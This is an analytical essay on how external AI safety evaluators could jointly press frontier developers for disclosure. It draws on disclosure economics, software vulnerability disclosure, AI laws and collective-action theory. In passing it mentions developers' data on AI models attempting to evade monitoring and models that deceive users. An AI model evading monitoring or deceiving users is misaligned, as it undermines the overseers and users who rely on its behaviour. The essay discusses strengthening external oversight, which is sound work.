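| 16 | 4 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 |

If a developer needs ten of the field's twelve evaluators, three of them (a quarter) can leave it short by holding out, but if it needs only four, nine (three quarters) must hold out. Each new qualified evaluator who is willing to work on the developer's terms raises the required number by one. If four enter the field, nine holdouts would no longer be enough, because the developer would still have seven evaluators to choose from.

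The condition does not account for differences in what evaluators can test. If only two of the twelve can test for dangerous biological capabilities and the developer needs one, those two can together block that part of the work whatever the other ten do. If the developer needs both, either can block it alone. A small coalition is therefore most likely to succeed if it includes every evaluator who can do a particular job that the developer cannot skip. But developers usually decide which subjects outsiders will test, so they can sometimes drop a subject instead of meeting a demand.

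Developers also have a lot of influence over *k*. At a meeting with White House officials on 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to refuse every auditor, but it can still meet the deadline if one qualified organisation accepts its terms. If a developer bound itself to the letter's condition that each company embed several organisations, *k* would rise, and a smaller group could hold out effectively in a later dispute.

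### Who could replace today's evaluators

The main objection to relying on scarcity is that it may not last. Consultancies have already entered the field, as Anthropic's choice of Faculty showed, and they have staff, security procedures and experience with corporate clients that small nonprofits lack. Accounting firms could follow. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a law that requires California to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. Licensed accountants who meet certain requirements are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence rules. This should make entry easier for large accounting firms, many of which could also want the developers as clients for other services.

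New specialist firms are another possibility. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a companion law under which a state agency must take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia already have government-recognised audit frameworks. Official recognition would give a newcomer some credibility before it had a record. But money is still an obstacle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and if their income comes from developers' fees, newcomers will find it costly to refuse developers' terms. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small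 assessors are especially vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could give developers credibility without needing their money. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that the government was considering how to verify companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Government staff are less likely to join a public campaign against a developer, and a company could present their approval as sufficient. But government institutes might press for more access than a nonprofit can get, especially if the law lets them insist on it.

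These possibilities weaken the argument from scarcity but do not yet defeat it. The Californian bodies will take years to set up, and a new firm won't have METR's record. Evaluators who hold out can also say publicly which terms they refused. If a replacement then accepts those terms, readers have a reason to discount its report, so the developer gets less credibility than the original evaluators would have given it. This works only if readers pay attention to who did the evaluation, and not just to whether the company has an external auditor.

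A successful hold-out could also speed up the search for replacements. Critics of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would rely on licensed private assessors, already worry about bottlenecks. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (amuseonx, 2026) argues that a shortage of assessors could work like a ban on new AI companies, and notes that the July version of the bill would have the government review the assessors' capacity and barriers to entry every year. If a dozen evaluators stopped work at once, legislators would have a strong reason to license more.

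### Whether refusal costs more than disclosure

Even a developer that can't replace its evaluators may choose to go without them rather than disclose. Let *V* be the value of the evaluation the developer would lose, *S* the damage from public suspicion, *P* the expected legal penalty, and *D* the loss from disclosure. The developer has reason to give in when *V* + *S* + *P* is greater than *D*.

But *D* may be enormous. Reuters described Anthropic and OpenAI as worried about trade secrets at a time when AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. If a training method gives a company a few months' lead, a good report from a nonprofit is unlikely to be worth as much. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report are consistent with this, since the company accepted the criticism instead of publishing the evidence. However, Anthropic risked only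 public suspicion, because METR had not made its work conditional on publication. We can't tell from this case what the company would have done if it had also stood to lose the evaluation.

*D* depends on the terms of the demand. It is lower if the developer lets an evaluator read a document on its premises than if it publishes the document, and lower if it lets the evaluator say that a passage is missing than if it restores the passage. In the agreements of 2026, developers mostly conceded more on access than on publication. The same evaluators might therefore win access, or the right to explain what they couldn't publish, but fail to win full publication.

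Making the demand to every developer at once could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of disclosure. If only one company publishes its safety methods, its rivals benefit and it gets nothing in return. If all the leading companies publish comparable material, each also learns from the others. The company furthest ahead would still lose the most, and its information is often what evaluators most want to see.

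### How outsiders interpret silence

Much of the harm to a developer that refuses disclosure can come from public suspicion, and economists have a theory of when such suspicion arises. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know their product's quality and can choose whether to reveal it. They showed that buyers should treat silence as bad news, and that sellers who expect this will disclose.

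Suppose a test scores the safety of AI models from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and developers know their own scores. The public assumes a silent developer has the average score of the developers it expects to be silent. If everyone stayed silent, that would be 50, so a developer with a score of 80 would gain by publishing. Once all those above 50 have published, the average among the silent falls to 25, and everyone above 25 wants to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

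The theory makes three demanding assumptions: the public knows that the developer has the information, publishing it costs nothing, and the audience can check it. Outside evaluators matter for the third, because a score that nobody can verify is only a claim. Two well-known papers relax the other two assumptions.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of disclosure, such as the benefit to competitors. If that cost equals 20 points in the example, developers with scores below 40 stay silent, and the public assigns them the group's average, 20. A developer with 50 still publishes because it keeps 30 after the cost, which is more than the 20 it would get by staying silent, while one with 35 would keep only 15. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer identifies the worst developers. If the cost reaches 50 points, nobody publishes.

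Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) covers the case in which a developer may have nothing to disclose, perhaps because it never ran the test, and can't prove that it didn't. If the chance of this is one in four, developers with scores below about 33 can hide among those without results, because the public can't tell them apart and assumes every silent developer scored about 33. If the chance is one in a hundred, only developers with scores below about 9 can hide this way.

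A public joint request can affect a developer's silence mainly through Dye's mechanism. Before the request, a developer that publishes nothing about, for example, its models' attempts to evade monitoring may have no data, or may not have thought of publishing it. Once evaluators ask for specific data by a certain date, the developer has to release it, say it has none, or refuse. Evaluators who have worked inside the company may be able to confirm that the data exists. A request from many evaluators is also harder to dismiss as the complaint of one organisation with unusual standards. If all developers receive the same request, the public can compare their answers.

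The request does much less to solve Verrecchia's problem. A developer can reply that publication would help competitors or criminals, and this may be true. The request should therefore leave out whatever a careful developer would have good reason to withhold. Otherwise careful and careless developers will both refuse, and the public will learn very little from their refusals. The September letter was weak here because companies could accept some of its broad conditions without ever giving a refusal that outsiders could interpret.

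People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found in a laboratory experiment that participants with unfavourable information tended to withhold it, and that those on the other side were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they received repeated feedback. Evaluators could help by publishing a plain record of what they requested and what each company declined, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

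### Evidence from software security

The best evidence that publication can move a reluctant company comes from software. When someone finds a security flaw, the vendor may be slow to fix it, because most of the harm from a delay falls on its customers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of such flaws, adopted a policy of telling the vendor first and, by default, publishing the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready.

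In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang combined the Center's records with data from SecurityFocus, a database of vulnerabilities. For vendors that had not yet released a fix, they estimated the chance of a release at any given moment before and after the flaw became public. Publication raised this chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than closed-source vendors. A second public data set gave consistent results.

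They also found that vendors were slower to fix flaws the Center had not disclosed. This suggests a respected coordinator with a known policy gets a better response than scattered publication does, though the Center may also have handled different kinds of flaws. The study measures the effect of publication better than the effect of threatening it, because a vendor that hurries to beat a deadline releases its fix before anything is public.

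Some theory and weaker evidence from software security suggest that the threat of publication makes vendors act sooner. In the mathematical model of *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, 2008), vendors typically release fixes later than would be best for society, and a shorter period before publication makes them move faster. Project Zero, a Google team that normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it sent them under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. There was no comparison group without a deadline, so vendors may have improved for other reasons.

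AI evaluators can apply this result only in part. A security researcher already has the damaging information and usually needs nobody's permission to publish it, but an embedded evaluator learns it from the developer under a contract that restricts publication. The comparison fits best when evaluators find a fault in a publicly available model, or when their contract lets them publish after a fixed period. The time-limited redaction process demanded in the letter would move embedded evaluators closer to the security researchers' position. Vendors can also end most of the embarrassment by releasing a fix, whereas an AI developer may not know how to correct a model that deceives its users.

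A formal model of auditing points to the same weakness. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd*, Yang, Zhang and Zhu (2024) considered a developer that promises users a certain level of privacy but can gain accuracy by secretly providing less. The users act as auditors, and some find information harder to obtain than others. Those who find it hard learn little and stay close to their initial beliefs, so a dishonest developer is more likely to escape detection. The developer moves first and is less likely to break its promise when the auditors can get information easily. These auditors make no joint demand, so the model doesn't cover the evaluators' case. But it suggests that adding signatories to a letter won't put much pressure on a developer if none of them can find out what it is hiding.

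### How legal duties change the cost of refusing

A law can discourage refusal by penalising it or by requiring the developer to hire an evaluator. The voluntary accord of September does neither. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies also don't have to publish their audit results.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days,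 or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a failure to publish or report, so evaluators can't enforce the law themselves. The law may still help them indirectly. Everyone now knows that assessments of internal use exist, so developers lose the excuse in Dye's theory that there might be nothing to disclose. Evaluators can also ask for a specific document, but a developer can answer that it has already given the summary to the proper authority.

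SB 53 does not require outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted in February that audit provisions could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

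New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version required third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the department may still consider further reporting or publication requirements. If developers reject a joint demand, evaluators could therefore take it to the department, which could adopt it as a rule without any evaluator having to hold out.

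Illinois went further than either state. Its July 2026 law is the first in the country to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From then on, a developer covered by the law can't respond to a hold-out by going without an auditor, though it can still hire one from outside the group.

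The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these duties began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which could give evaluators access without a contract with the developer.

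Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which, as Koivula and Tlaie note, sets out when independent assessments are necessary. But the Code lets a company proceed without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. If every qualified evaluator refused a company's terms, the company could argue that this exception applied. Evaluators would need to show that they had been available on reasonable conditions, and a published joint standard would help them do so.

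In the United States, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The version introduced in July would have required annual independent audits of large developers. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have had to retain organisations licensed by the Commerce Department for continuing assessment. The department could have suspended a company's AI development if there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. As of 4 December, the new version still relied on independent verification organisations but set no binding federal safety standards and left stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

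The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model and would use independent organisations as assessors, so a developer without an assessor might be unable to release its product. The rival SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would then face tougher scrutiny but need METR or Apollo less, so a refusal by those organisations to take part would harm them less.

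## Free-riding and the sharing of costs

A hold-out works only if enough evaluators join it, but each has a reason to leave it to the others, because anything the developer publishes will also be available to evaluators that kept working with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions for this temptation: a member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, the member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and its choice has little effect on what the others do. Sometimes a few members then do the work for everyone, and sometimes they all wait and nobody gets anything.

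Evaluators can contribute by spending resources, for instance on lawyers or drafting common terms, or by turning down contracts they would otherwise accept. The temptation to free-ride is usually stronger when contributing means refusing work, because an evaluator that accepts the contracts anyway keeps its access as well as saving effort.

### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the problem. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, attacked the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to advance it. The argument has four premises:

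1. The group wants a public good, so members who don't contribute can still enjoy it.
2. A member who contributes pays the full cost of the contribution but gets only part of the benefit.
3. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the others, so nobody reacts if that member stops.
4. Members act rationally and in their own interest.

If all four are true, members will contribute nothing, even if they all want the good and agree on how to get it. The group can solve this problem only through coercion or what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. Olson points out that even nation states have to tax their citizens, despite the patriotism they can draw on, because voluntary contributions would not pay for basic services.

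Small groups are different, because one member may gain enough to make the effort worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of the good to the whole group, *F* the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and *C* the cost of the good. The member will pay the whole cost if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. Olson calls a group with at least one such member privileged, and expects it to get the good, perhaps without any organisation. In an intermediate group, no member would pay the whole cost, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes. It may get the good, but only with some coordination. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so it needs selective incentives.

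The few dozen evaluation organisations are, by size, what Olson calls an intermediate group. If Apollo Research refused a contract and Transluce signed the same one, others in the field would probably hear of it. But Olson defines noticeability by what members know, and evaluators often can't see one another's terms. OpenAI's contract excerpts make the terms of an agreement confidential, so an evaluator could accept weak conditions without its peers finding out. Such secrecy makes a small field more like a latent group, and publishing the terms, as Transluce did in November, counteracts this. The individuals who signed the September letter were closer to a latent group, since hardly anyone would have noticed one missing signature among 200.

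When a goal is cheap, evaluators may form a privileged group, in which at least one member has reason to pay the full cost alone. METR, for example, could easily pay by itself for a public register of what each developer has refused to disclose.

Olson's theory fits evaluators imperfectly. Olson stressed that each member's fraction of the benefit shrinks as a group grows. With published information, the fraction shrinks only because the total benefit grows. An incident log is as useful to METR with fifty readers as with five. Growth in the field therefore doesn't weaken anyone's reason to seek disclosure, though it does make it harder to organise and to spot free-riding.

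Olson also warned that the theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations, and most evaluators are nonprofits. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, as saying that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". An organisation that counts the public's gain as its own has more reason to work for disclosure than its direct use of the information would suggest. But nonprofits also have to protect their staff, donors and access, so they too can be tempted to let others take the risk.

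### When one volunteer is enough

Some parts of a campaign need only one evaluator, such as drafting a set of terms, publicly asking a developer for a named document, or keeping a list of refusals. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled such situations in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* players gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. A player would rather act than see nobody act, but would most like someone else to act.

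Suppose the players are alike and can't talk, and each stays out with probability *q*. A player who volunteers gains *b* − *c* for certain. A player who stays out gains *b* unless all *n* − 1 others stay out too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1), so its average gain is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). In equilibrium the two gains must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the better option. This gives *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The results below assume that acting costs a quarter of what each player stands to gain.

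| Evaluators | Chance that each one volunteers | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% |

As the group grows, the chance of failure rises towards 25%, the ratio of cost to benefit, but never exceeds it. Failure is much less likely when the cost is lower relative to the benefit. If acting costs a twentieth of the benefit, twenty evaluators fail about 4% of the time. In equilibrium, each evaluator gains *b* − *c* on average, exactly what it would get by always doing the job itself. The presence of others doesn't raise its average gain, because the times when somebody else acts are offset by the times when nobody does.

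Jeroen Weesie and Axel Franzen showed that even when volunteers split the cost, each player still volunteers less often as the group grows, according to *Experimental Implementation of the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma on NISQ Hardware* (2026).

The formula predicts that people volunteer less in larger groups and that larger groups fail more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that laboratory experiments confirm the first prediction but typically not the second.

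The formula also assumes that the players are alike, but evaluators differ. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested groups in which one member could act at a lower cost than the rest. In their experiment with 252 students, a "thief" could take money from a group of two or five victims, and any one victim could pay to recover the money for everybody. When all victims faced the same cost, each was less likely to act in the larger group. When one victim's cost was 25 units and the others' was 35, groups came to rely on the lower-cost victim without discussing it. Over repeated rounds, the lower-cost victims came to act equally often in groups of both sizes.

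METR is an obvious candidate for this role because it has more money and a longer record than most evaluators. It has already done much work that others can use. In June 2025 it published its views on what companies should share about the risks of their models, and in July 2026 it set out the questions that outside investigations of misaligned agents should answer and the access they might require. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* explains that equal players who can't communicate struggle to settle on one volunteer, but evaluators can talk to each other. Tasks that need only one organisation are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a joint demand. However, Przepiorka and Diekmann caution that inequality among members may help only when a fixed number of them must contribute in full. In experiments where every extra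 contribution adds a little to the good, inequality has made cooperation worse.

### When a demand needs several evaluators

When evaluators hold out for disclosure, one evaluator's refusal achieves little if the developer can hire somebody else. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of problem, in which a group gets a good only if enough of its members contribute, in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984).

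Suppose there are five evaluators, at least three must refuse for the refusal to succeed, and the cost is again a quarter of the benefit. One evaluator's refusal makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four also refuse. An evaluator who expects nobody else to refuse would only lose by refusing, so it is an equilibrium for all five not to refuse. This can't happen in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is always enough. But it is also an equilibrium for three evaluators to refuse while the other two don't, because each of the three is needed.

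There are also equilibria in which all five refuse with the same probability *p*. Evaluators are indifferent when the chance that exactly two of the other four refuse, 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², equals the cost-to-benefit ratio of one quarter. This happens when *p* is about 29% or about 71%. The demand succeeds 14% of the time at the lower probability and 86% of the time at the higher one. The same evaluators with the same costs can therefore have very different chances of success, depending on what they expect of one another. If the cost rose above 37.5% of the benefit, there would be no equilibrium of this kind.

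One risk for contributors is that the effort fails despite their help. In the model used by *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013), volunteers bear their cost whether or not enough others join them. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared this arrangement with one that refunds contributions if the group falls short. A refund removes the fear of wasting a contribution but leaves the temptation to let others reach the threshold.

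Robyn Dawes, John Orbell, Randy Simmons and Alphons van de Kragt tested the two motives separately in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986). Participants chose whether to give some money towards a bonus that everyone would receive if enough people gave. A money-back guarantee raised contributions only modestly. Contributions rose much more under a rule that made everyone pay once the group had succeeded, so that nobody could profit by staying out. Refunds looked more useful in *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions* (1999), where Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes let people give any part of their money. A guarantee helped these groups reach the required total, especially when that total was high.

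Communication has a clearer effect. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983), van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes found that groups allowed to talk usually agreed on exactly who would contribute, and were more successful than groups that could not talk. People also respond to how much they can rely on others. In *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, participants contributed more often when the group needed four contributors than when it needed two.

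Evaluators could copy the refund by signing pledges that take effect only when, say, eight organisations have signed. Each would then risk little by signing early, but the guarantee wouldn't return the weeks spent on negotiation or repair relations with a developer that heard about the plan. Evaluators also couldn't copy the rule that worked best for Dawes and colleagues, because they can't make outsiders contribute after a success. Their main advantage is that a few dozen organisations can talk to one another and decide who will do what, as long as their non-disclosure agreements let them compare terms.

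### What taking part costs

Staff time is one of the larger costs. METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Apollo's placement at OpenAI commits six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Assuming a researcher costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the placement costs about $600,000. A campaign over terms would need some of the same people, probably including the senior ones who negotiate with developers.

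For METR, researchers are scarcer than money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC (2026) compared this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments would pay for all three at that rate for more than four years, although METR has since expanded its plans. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

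METR's researchers already have a lot to do. Between March and June 2026, they published a risk assessment based on access to internal models at four developers, reviewed companies' own assessments, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Any week they spend on a joint campaign takes a week from this work, and a donation can't quickly replace that time.

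Most evaluators are much poorer. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for testing whether AI models manipulate people. Neither grant is the recipient's whole budget, but a long legal dispute could use up either. Commercial evaluators can raise money from investors. Vals AI, which builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

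Contract negotiation is hardest on small organisations, because a five-person group has to read the same clauses as METR. Several evaluators can reduce this work by agreeing on standard terms. Their lawyers then need to draft the terms only once, and each evaluator can start its own talks from the common text. Saving this work gives evaluators a reason to write a standard together even if they doubt that developers will accept it.

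The cost of legal risk is harder to estimate. A developer could accuse an evaluator of breaking its confidentiality agreement, and a joint refusal to work with a developer might also raise questions under competition law. Evaluators that hold developers' secrets must also protect those secrets from outsiders. METR worked with security consultants to investigate its two incidents in 2026 (METR, 2026).

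Evaluators that hold out for disclosure risk different losses. METR takes no fees from developers, so they can't cut off its income, but it would lose a lot of the access to unreleased models and internal records that its assessments depend on. A small firm that lives on developers' fees may have little access to lose but risk going out of business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University described such a firm's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

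Evaluators may also lose informal help from people inside the company. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, though the company disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If they are, the dismissals have made evaluators' work harder even though their contracts haven't changed.

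### Splitting the bill

Suppose evaluators A, B and C value a disclosure at 60, 30 and 10, and the campaign to win it costs 45. Together they would gain 100, so the campaign is well worth paying for. The table compares four ways of dividing the cost.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 15 | −5 |
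| Shares in proportion to value | 27 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 33 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| A pays everything | 45 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 10 |

If the cost were split equally, C would drop out, because it would have to pay 15 for something it values at 10. A and B would then each have to pay 22.5, leaving B with a net gain of only 7.5, while C would still get its benefit of 10 without paying.

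Proportional shares leave all three better off than without the campaign. So does the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that credits each member with the average amount it adds to the group's net gain, taken over every order in which the three could join. A alone would gain a net 15, A and B together 45, A and C together 25, and all three 55. B and C can't afford the campaign without A, so they would gain nothing. The averages are 35 for A, 15 for B and 5 for C, which correspond to payments of 25, 15 and 5.

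Neither rule removes the temptation to leave, although both look fair. A values the disclosure at more than the whole cost, so it would pay all 45 if it had to, which makes this a privileged group in Olson's terms. B and C know that A would pay. B gains 16.5 under proportional shares but 30 if it contributes nothing and A carries on. If A threatened to abandon the campaign unless the others paid, they would have little reason to believe it, because A would lose the net gain of 15 it makes even when paying alone. Olson called the result a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

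Companies that share security costs can face the same difficulty. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) models firms whose risks, such as contaminated food or a data breach, spread to their partners. When firms knew only their own costs, they had a clear incentive to cooperate across the whole network and share the costs. When costs and actions were public, sometimes no division of costs kept every firm in, because a firm could see the others pay and benefit without joining. The setting is far from AI evaluation, but evaluators may face a similar problem because disclosure campaigns and the disclosures they win are usually public.

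A could get a better deal by committing in advance. For example, a donor might release A's 27 only after B and C had put in their 18. Until then, A would have no money to rescue the campaign, so B and C's contributions would be pivotal. This works only if B and C believe the donor will not relent, since otherwise they have a reason to wait.

If the campaign were more expensive, at 95, the group would need all three members, and nobody could free-ride. But C, which gains only 10, could demand a concession by threatening to leave and block a disclosure worth 90 to the others. Olson raised this problem with pledges that require everyone's agreement, since each member can hold out for a bribe.

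Evaluators also don't know how much the others value disclosure. If costs are shared in proportion to that value, each evaluator has a reason to understate it. Contributing in kind can avoid some of this problem, for example when an organisation with little money gives technical advice or helps to draft the terms, but the others must still judge what that help is worth.

### Pooled funds and legal defence

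Donors can spare evaluators the free-riding problem by paying the costs themselves. The Audacious Project, a funding collective housed at the conference organisation TED, brings together large philanthropists such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. It committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities (RAND, 2024). About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The two organisations planned to share their methods widely so that newcomers could start evaluating more cheaply. Philanthropists who want a public benefit don't need to recover their costs from other evaluators, so free-riding matters less to them.

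Developers could instead pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund to which leading companies would contribute, for instance, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate the assessors assigned to each company. The fund would also have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere. Anthropic has said that, in the long term, funding should come from pooled or government sources.

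With such a fund, an evaluator could criticise a developer without losing its fee, because the developer would not be paying it. But the companies could be slow to set up the fund, since each would benefit from a credible system of evaluation even if its rivals paid for it. They would also be unlikely to finance a campaign against themselves, so an evaluator would still need other money for that. Critics have raised questions about the donors behind the AI Evaluator Forum too.

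A legal defence fund works like insurance. Suppose that each of ten evaluators has a one-in-twenty chance each year of facing a lawsuit that costs $2 million to defend. The average cost is $100,000 a year each, but an evaluator with a budget of $500,000 could not survive a lawsuit. If all ten paid $100,000 a year into a common fund, two years of contributions would pay for one defence, and a donor could put in enough at the start to cover an early case. The fund could also discourage lawsuits meant to exhaust a small opponent. Software security offers a precedent. In 2023 Google provided initial funding for the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which supports researchers who face legal threats over good-faith work.

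The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and a joint hold-out would break that assumption. A developer that sued one participant might sue them all over the same conduct. The fund would still be useful if one legal defence could serve everyone, but ten separate cases would empty it immediately.

Another advantage of a defence fund is that its managers can pay legal costs only for evaluators that keep to the joint terms, whereas anyone can read a published incident log. This makes legal protection a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and it helps most with a need that the 2026 agreements left largely unmet.

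### Cheap signatures and competition for access

The September letter is consistent with this account, even though more than 200 people signed it when they could have left it to others. Signing takes minutes, shows that the signatory cares about the issue, and puts their name on a list with Geoffrey Hinton's. People have no reason to free-ride when the personal benefit of taking part outweighs the effort. Drafting the letter and collecting the signatures took more work, but a few volunteers can do that kind of task.

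Because signing involves so little sacrifice, a developer can't infer from a long list of names that any evaluator would give up a contract. Evaluators could also gain reputation from larger sacrifices, because readers and donors may trust an evaluator more if it has turned down bad terms. But they have to hear about the refusal, which is another reason for evaluators to publish what developers offer them.

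Competition between evaluators is a more serious problem than the letter's low cost. Olson noted that lobbying groups usually welcome new members, because a newcomer shares the cost without using up the benefit, whereas firms in a market want their rivals to leave, because they compete for the same sales. Evaluators are in both situations, because they can share published information without loss but must compete for a developer's limited desks and staff time for supervising visitors.

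Anthropic's rules build in this competition. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level when the company announced the arrangement in October.

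An evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason not to antagonise Anthropic. Its prospects may even improve if others hold out for disclosure, because the company then has fewer candidates to choose from. A free-rider usually just saves its contribution, but here it can also take a place that the others have given up.

Some evidence suggests the rivalry is milder than this. METR can't hire enough people to do all the work it wants to do, so it gains little by keeping others out, and it has released its evaluation platform, Hawk, as open-source software for other organisations to use. Evaluators with little access or money have more reason to compete, though, because working with a leading developer could make their reputation.

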